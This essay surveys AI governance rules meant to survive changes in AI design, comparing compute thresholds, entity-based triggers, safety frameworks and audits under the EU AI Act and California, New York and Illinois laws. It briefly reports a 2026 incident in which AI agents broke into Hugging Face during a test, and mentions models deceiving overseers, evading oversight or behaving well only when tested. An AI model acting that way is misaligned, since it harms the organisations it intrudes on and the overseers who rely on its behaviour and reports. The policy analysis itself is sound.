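# AI governance tools that do not depend on how a system is built: how they work and whether they are enough

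## A change of AI design and the rules proposed to survive it

AI governance is the law, technical standards and company practice that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governance of the strongest systems is recent and took shape around one kind of system, the large language model. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developer then adjusts it to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Only a few companies can afford to build the best of these models. Legislators have relied on there being one kind of system and few makers, because a rule is easier to write and enforce when officials know the product and can list the companies that make it.

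It is an open question whether such rules would still work if AI systems were designed differently. Some proposed measures, such as published safety plans and whistleblower protections, seem to depend less on how a system works inside. Several also appeal to people who agree on little else about AI.

### Architectures and paradigm shifts

An AI system's architecture is its basic design, meaning how it is structured, how it learns and how it runs. Today's leading models share much of their design. They are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the output. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, one long and expensive run over trillions of fragments of text. Developers then refine the model, and after release its numbers generally stay fixed until the next version.

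A paradigm shift is a change in the dominant way of building the most capable AI systems, not just a larger model of the same kind. One example might be a move to systems that keep learning after release, since their abilities could change after their developers tested them. Another candidate is the world model, which learns how an environment behaves, often from video or from acting in it, and predicts the results of an action. Such a system need not reason in words, so inspectors could lose the written reasoning they can sometimes read in a language model. Far more efficient training might change who can afford to build the most capable systems while leaving their design largely the same.

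Informed people disagree about whether a shift in AI design is needed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", think the present approach will not reach what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans do, only faster and cheaper. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, they hold that scaling up language models in a laboratory will not achieve it, and that the work will need a feedback loop with the real world. They do not predict that the present approach will be replaced quickly, and they suggest in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

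Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the other side. He co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years. He and his co-authors see current developments as early signs of strong AGI. They expect continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI systems automate AI research, and they do not think a break with present methods has to come first.

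### How a rule can assume present methods

The EU AI Act contains an example of a rule built on current practice, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines in detail. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can enter that class because evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities or because the European Commission decides that it does. The article also presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing work.

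The case for using a count of arithmetic operations as a proxy for danger rests on how pretraining has behaved. Researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls at a predictable rate as its developer adds computing power and data. Lower error correlates reasonably well with practical ability. Large-scale computing is also scarce and expensive, so an official who tracks the chips can tell roughly who is about to build what, and can leave everyone else alone.

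Reasoning models weaken the link between training computation and ability, because they improve partly by doing more computation when they answer a question. Article 51 counts the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo thinks officials would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover this later computation. A design that learned the same skills with a hundredth of the training computation would fall below the threshold.

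As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and requires it to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo doubts that this helps as much as it seems to. An office with few staff needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine, so the number will probably matter more than the word "presumption" implies. He also suspects that regulators have quietly relied on knowing who the leading companies are.

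His forecast deserves more caution than his legal analysis. He wrote in early 2025, when press reports described disappointing results from the latest large pretraining runs, and he acknowledged that others disputed the reports. But the weakness he found in Article 51 exists even if pretraining is still improving models, as long as a good share of new ability comes from elsewhere.

A rule is architecture-agnostic if its coverage, duties, evidence and enforcement do not depend on one AI design. Article 51 shows why the four need separate treatment. Its computing threshold, which is part of coverage, depends on present methods. The duties that follow, which include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, could apply to a machine of almost any design, provided the law covered it.

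### Six tools, before and after harm

Lawyers divide regulation into ex ante tools, such as tests, permits and standards, which act before harm occurs, and ex post tools, such as liability, investigation and penalties, which act afterward. The division depends on when harm occurs, not when the product is released, so a company that monitors a released model and withdraws it before anyone gets hurt has acted ex ante. Liability complicates the division a little, because a court orders payment only after an injury, but the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful beforehand.

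Six tools recur in proposals for rules that would outlast a change of design.

- A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages the severe risks of its models.
- Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and review of evidence on how a product behaves after release.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell an authority about defined dangerous events, such as the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
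- Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish workers who disclose risks or violations, and may give them a channel for doing so.
- An outcome-based standard fixes the result that a product must achieve and leaves the method to the maker.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm recover compensation from whoever the law holds responsible.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends several of these tools together: whistleblower protection, independent evaluation, public disclosure and a system for reporting adverse events. It does so on the ground that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious failure. It also advises legislators to make thresholds replaceable, so that a state can stop using computing power as a measure altogether, as well as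 change the number. However, the report is explicitly about the present "technological paradigm" of foundation models, the broad class of large general-purpose models that includes language models, and separate evidence is needed to show that the tools would also suit the next paradigm.

### The main laws in December 2026

Three American states now have laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. All three laws define the term by the computing power used in training and impose the heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues.

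California came first. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the approved text was milder than the one the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that day through a portal that opened on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá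 a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices. Some provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, while the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028. Lawyers disagree about when the whistleblower provisions take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 2028.

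The rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, have applied since August 2, 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission was to gain the power to fine providers of these models on August 2, 2026.

The United States has no federal counterpart. President Trump's administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of the three is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

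### The claim that opponents can agree

The state laws resemble one another partly because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, in September 2024. The bills that followed in 2025 focused on transparency and dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

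Kokotajlo had already tried to find common ground in October 2024, with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed SB 1047. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become and how far government should step in. In a TIME article, "4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development", they proposed that developers disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them, before release. They also proposed that developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, that developers explain why they believe a system is safe, and that whistleblowers receive legal protection. Legislators could adopt these measures without first deciding whether Kokotajlo or Ball is right about the danger. Disclosure would warn the public if Kokotajlo is right, and it would burden developers far less than a licensing regime if Ball's lower estimate is closer to the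 truth.

A year later the joint essay in Asterisk extended the exercise. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They had expected to identify strong near-term disagreements at a workshop that July and were surprised that they couldn't. The essay lists eleven points of agreement. All of them expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet and thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that AI systems might soon match experts on most existing tests and still fail to book an ordinary flight at the end of the decade.

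Their shared policies start from the view that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The group therefore wanted current AI to have no autonomous control over critical systems. Developers would have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their models are safe to use, and independent auditors would examine those models. The group also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. Officials would watch for secret attempts to rapidly accelerate AI development.

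They still disagree about a lot. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that real-world obstacles would slow a system that improves itself, while the others expect its abilities to grow explosively. They would rely on outside controls even for advanced systems. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment indispensable.

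The group wrote a common policy list anyway because forecasts may stay unsettled for years, and legislators need measures that make sense whichever one comes true. A small set of tools worth having under any forecast can serve as the core of a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument in AI as Normal Technology while the essay was still in preparation. They wrote that agreement on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs, and that if governments cannot manage the relatively easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones.

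Still, a joint text that six people agreed on through discussion is weak evidence of a wider consensus. Their list also covers only some of the six tools. It includes disclosure, reporting and whistleblower protection, but not liability or outcome-based standards. Liability was also among the things the 2025 state bills left out.

The group looked for policies that hold regardless of the timeline, but such policies can still assume that AI systems are built as they are today. For example, the group wants auditors to evaluate systems during training and at the end of it, and a system that never stops learning has no end of training. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that their general outlook applies to any kind of AI. Caputo, who also puts transparency first, warns that transparency becomes harder if many smaller companies reach the frontier, because regulators would struggle to cover them all.

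Two objections apply even if the rules are well drafted. One is that the tools take effect too late, because a report or a lawsuit cannot undo irreversible harm. The other is that settling for them displaces stronger rules, because a legislature that has passed a modest law may consider the subject closed or forbid others to pass stricter ones.

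## What makes a rule depend on a system's design

A rule about AI has four parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a company, model or event under the rule, and the duty is what the covered party must do. The evidence is whatever someone measures or records to see whether the party fulfilled the duty. Enforcement is the checking and punishing, including who does them and what powers they have.

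The computing threshold in Article 51 ties the EU's trigger to present methods, but other parts of a rule can have the same weakness. A law might cover every AI product that hospitals buy, whatever its design, but require inspectors to read the product's written reasoning, which some designs would not produce. Or the whole text might be neutral about design, but the agency enforcing it might find companies by tracking purchases of the chips that today's models need.

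### SB 53, part by part

The trigger for California's SB 53 depends heavily on how AI is built today, but the duties it imposes mostly do not. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines an AI model broadly enough to cover almost any machine that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs. It then defines a foundation model more narrowly, as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes.

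A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators added the revenue test while considering the bill. In a July 2025 analysis, a California Assembly committee put the figure at $100 million and said the test was meant to protect smaller startups.

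The duties could apply to many kinds of AI system. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Some details still reflect current practice. For example, the release report is due for each new or "substantially modified" model, which depends on models coming in versions.

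SB 53 relies on the developer for most of the evidence. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how it will assess them, so the statute contains no fixed test that a new design could make obsolete. But the evidence can be only as good as the developer's tests. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement does not depend on how a system works, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it has the same limits as the trigger.

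The Hugging Face breach shows how that trigger can affect whether an incident must be reported. SB 53 requires a report only if the incident pertains to a frontier model, however large the company is. The Institute for Law & AI points out in its recommended amendments to the law that public data do not confirm whether training the internal OpenAI model chiefly responsible took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and its involvement would satisfy this part of the trigger if its training passed the threshold. The event would still have to fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which is a separate difficulty. An outsider therefore cannot tell from public data whether the breach meets even the size requirement, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same if the model had been ten times smaller.

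SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below its 10²⁶ training-compute threshold. LawAI proposes making reporting compulsory for all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those it has not released or is still training, because it thinks more efficient algorithms will very probably soon produce models below the threshold that surpass today's best. The amendment would cover small models at large laboratories but not at small ones, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, at least one model above the threshold.

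SB 53 already uses a wider trigger in its whistleblower chapter, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. A worker's warning can therefore concern a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. Legislators can evidently loosen one trigger in a statute without rewriting the rest.

They also expected the main definitions to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the Legislature can make the changes. According to the statute's findings, smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later, and this may require further legislation. *Trust but Verify*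 (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

### The European threshold and the word "model"

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one that California, New York and Illinois use, so it covers more models. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold, but no official in California can do so because the state's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model. A Trump administration executive order on a voluntary federal scheme sets no threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide what the scheme covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The director can adapt to changes in the technology, but companies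 cannot tell from the order whether the scheme will include them.

The EU's trigger also depends on a distinction between a model and a system. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act treats a model as essentially a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a system as a particular arrangement that puts a model to use. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, and added the chapter on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The extra duties on the most capable AI apply to models but rely on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for systems.

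Caputo thinks the word "model" is becoming a problem, because systems and agents may replace models as the significant sources of risk. An agent's abilities come partly from the software and tools around the model and from the computing power it uses while it works. Two companies could build products on identical weights, and one product could be much more dangerous than the other. The distinction between model and system would be even harder to apply to a design whose learning, memory and software could not be divided into a fixed set of weights and everything else.

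The Act can also miss a dangerous system with a familiar design if the system hasn't been released, because the Act generally applies only to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to European officials, but LawAI thinks the more natural legal ground for the report was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026, during the incident. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, which in LawAI's reading could not have triggered the reporting duty by itself.

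### Covering the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and later worked with Kokotajlo on transparency, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would cover large AI developers as businesses and address their risky activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with financial regulation, which supervises the bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug law, by contrast, can concentrate on the product, because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. They think AI is more like banking, since a widely used system needs continuous protection against new attacks.

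Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training computation has become a poor measure. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly have missed it. Training computation is also increasingly hard to define. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether the computation behind that data should count. If a system keeps learning in use, the count might have to include all the computation it ever performs. And if a covered model discovers a far more efficient architecture, legislators would have to decide whether models with that architecture are covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that there are many possible answers and that each state may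 choose its own.

Another argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that some dangers don't come from any single model, so even a perfect measure of computation would miss them. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its security. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold, and get something more dangerous than a single large one. Regulating the developer also makes it easier to write duties that suit systems that change continuously. A covered developer could disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities in any system it is training, storing or using, instead of making a disclosure whenever it releases a "new model".

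Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if dangerous capabilities triggered regulation instead, developers would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would make the company subject to the law. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that much of the purpose of regulation at this stage is to find out.

Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The draft defines this research as developing or training broadly capable models on extensive, diverse datasets, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". A company with a very different method might dispute whether its spending counted. Legislators could easily remove the quoted words, but the draft shows that a definition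 can introduce assumptions about design even when the threshold is in dollars.

Revenue and spending tests also catch different companies. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would escape a revenue test but not a spending test. New York's RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). That text also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an agreement to replace the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

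Both states ended up with hybrid rules, under which a company's legal position depends on both its revenue and the size of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting operations. They are less worried about evasion. A developer might divide its spending among several companies, but courts and bank regulators have long treated firms under common control as one, and SB 53 similarly includes affiliates when it counts a company's revenue.

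Entity-based regulation is weakest at covering small or new firms. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company far below any spending or revenue threshold could build a system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for the many systems behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, which is reasonable but doesn't address the risk from smaller firms. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these firms, but it would also burden the startups it was meant to spare.

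### The case for keeping a computing threshold

Computing power still has practical advantages as a first filter. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, found it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, whereas users and injuries can be counted only after release.

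Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, proposes that officials require tests for dangerous abilities on every model above a compute threshold, and restrict a model only if the tests find something. On this view, a crude threshold does little harm, because a harmless large model is delayed only while it is tested. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive testing, which large companies could afford but startups could not. The article also argues that anyone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model is unlikely to then lie to a government about it.

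This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch too much, but a weaker one against the complaint that they miss things, because nobody tests a model that the filter has let through. Transformer suggests counting the computation used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, or adding a clause for models with abilities similar to those above the line. But applying that clause would require testing the smaller models, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary. Toner and Fist add that strict duties give companies a reason to account for computation creatively. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people have split large payments into smaller ones to avoid the reports.

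The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in July 2026, according to Mondaq's article on Illinois, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators could raise the threshold to keep the group small, but the efficiency improvements that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would let dangerous abilities appear in smaller models, which is a reason to lower it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which approves of SB 53's narrow scope, warns that a static threshold can become a worse measure of the capability it was meant to capture.

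The filter is therefore most useful for finding the companies likely to reach a new ability first, and much less useful for finding whoever reaches it later and more cheaply. A legislature could use it to identify those first companies and still apply some duties, such as incident reporting, to a wider group.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary systems help show which part of a rule would fail if a system's design changed. Each differs from today's systems in only one way, though the changes could occur together.

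The small efficient lab is a company of forty people that discovers a way to train models with much less computation. Its language model matches the best in the world after about 10²⁴ operations, well below both the American and the European compute thresholds. The company has little revenue and spends $50 million a year. Existing tests work on its model as they would on any other, so the difficulty is in the trigger, the condition that determines whether a rule applies.

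The continual learner is a system from a large developer that every current law covers. It keeps learning from its work after release, and copies in different workplaces learn different things. The developer tested it thoroughly in January, but by June some copies can do things that none could do then, even though no one has released a new version. This case raises doubts about duties that begin with a release and about evidence that describes a system at one moment.

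The local system runs on a computer sold in shops. Its developer, a large company, published the weights, and thousands of people have copied and altered them. The developer cannot see what these people do with their copies, send them corrections or switch the copies off. Officials can identify the original developer, but they have no practical list of the people who run the system and no data center where they could stop it, so most of the difficulty is in monitoring and enforcement.

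The unreadable system is a world model that never puts its plans into words. Its developer is large, well known and willing to cooperate. The trigger covers this developer and the duties are clear, but the evidence is poor. Inspectors can watch what the system does in a test, but they cannot interpret its internal states with their present methods. If it behaves well, they cannot tell whether it would do the same when the stakes were real.

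## Publishing safety frameworks and test results

A developer usually knows far more about its system than anyone outside the company, and a new design would probably widen that gap. Laws on safety frameworks are meant to narrow it by requiring the developer to publish how it assesses danger and report on each model, and by holding it accountable for what it has written.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

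Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

A typical framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which that ability becomes a serious concern. It describes the tests that will show whether a model is near the threshold. It then promises to put safeguards in place, such as tighter security or filters on the model's answers, before releasing a model that crosses the threshold.

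SB 53 makes the practice compulsory for large frontier developers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds and tests for them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

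The developer publishes the framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

It must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day the model is released. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. A frontier developer with less revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

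Penalties give these documents their legal force. A large developer may have to pay if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. It may also have to pay for breaking the framework, even if its statements were honest. In the full text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the ban on false statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the clause on breaking one's own framework has none. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the whole law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

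Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete text for five years. An investigator could examine a suspicious deletion later, though the public could not.

### What California, New York and the EU ask for

The three sets of rules differ in what the public sees and in what a breach can cost.

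| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with a framework that gives details | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| For the authority | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Full framework and full model reports |
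| Which authority | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act itself, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The added words could matter because the new office can make rules, as the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, and might use that power to explain how much detail is enough. Both states expect a summary of internal risk every three months, but a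 developer that wants another schedule needs the office's agreement in New York and only has to notify the state in California.

The European Code puts more weight on what companies send the regulator. A company that has signed its safety chapter sends the AI Office its framework, and then a report on each covered model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable, so officials can examine its reasoning as well as its test results. Because the Code is voluntary, any fine would be for breaching the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

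For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would equal less than half an hour of revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment reduced New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's maximum was also once $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Repeated violations could add up, and a state lawsuit might hurt a company's reputation more than its finances. Still, a developer in close competition could decide that releasing a model on time is worth a $1 million penalty.

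### Trust but verify

The California laws grew out of a principle that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify" in their 2025 report for Governor Newsom. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the state should draw on it, but the state should also have some independent means of checking their claims. The report took the idea partly from the history of consumer products and energy, and recommended legal protection for outside evaluators so that people other than the developers could test the models.

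The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published in November 2026, explains why legislators might choose this over detailed rules. Acting early may lock in bad rules, but waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the problem by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, government bodies check their claims, and legislators learn what a stricter law should contain. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also leaves one of the hardest choices, how detailed the frameworks should be, to the officials who carry out the law.

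California has so far relied more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state does receive the summaries of internal risk, but the developer writes them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed SB 53, had included audits in his earlier bill, SB 1047. He said in February 2026 that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

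Illinois has gone further on paper. SB 315 requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether it has adequate internal controls to keep complying. The controls matter because a company can follow its framework for a year through luck or the efforts of one careful employee.

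The law requires auditors to be competent and free of conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification.

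However, such an audit checks a developer only against its own promises. The auditor can find that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, or ran the test and ignored the result, but a developer that promised only weak tests and ran them faithfully could pass. The developer also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing. Even if a rule bars the auditor from owning shares, the auditor still wants to be hired again.

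There may not be many qualified auditors either. The Carnegie report's contributors illustrate how small the field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers and a leader of the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers now works for the state office that receives the developers' reports. These moves don't show that the contributors' work was biased, but a state that wants independent experts will often recruit from the same group as the companies those experts would examine.

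Verification is weak elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws and guidance in places that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and similarly found that most had institutions in place but were weaker on technical evaluation and verification. Both studies measured what governments have set up, so neither shows whether developers in those countries behave worse.

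### Companies still decide what to promise

The largest weakness of framework laws is that they specify what a developer must disclose but let the developer decide how safe to be. SB 53 lets developers set their own danger thresholds and does not itself forbid them from releasing a model that crosses one. It can even discourage ambitious promises. Since a company may have to pay a penalty for breaking its framework, it has a reason to commit to very little, and its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

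There is a case for letting developers decide what their frameworks contain, because tests fixed in law could become obsolete. Publishing their methods also exposes developers to criticism from rivals and researchers, who may notice a bad threshold sooner than a state agency would. This works only if somebody reads the documents and a developer with a poor framework faces consequences.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a company can revise a promise. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than the required safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

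When it announced the change, Anthropic said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act on safety. It said some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, were probably beyond any company acting alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

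The argument about competitors is serious because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But it is strongest when several companies are close in capability, which is also when commercial pressure is greatest and a promise to pause would have mattered most.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate document in December 2025 to satisfy the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Even if the pledge had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require the justification to be good. The law does prevent a company from keeping a promise on its website while quietly ignoring it.

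In an early dispute over compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its overseers or acting on its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If so, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect.

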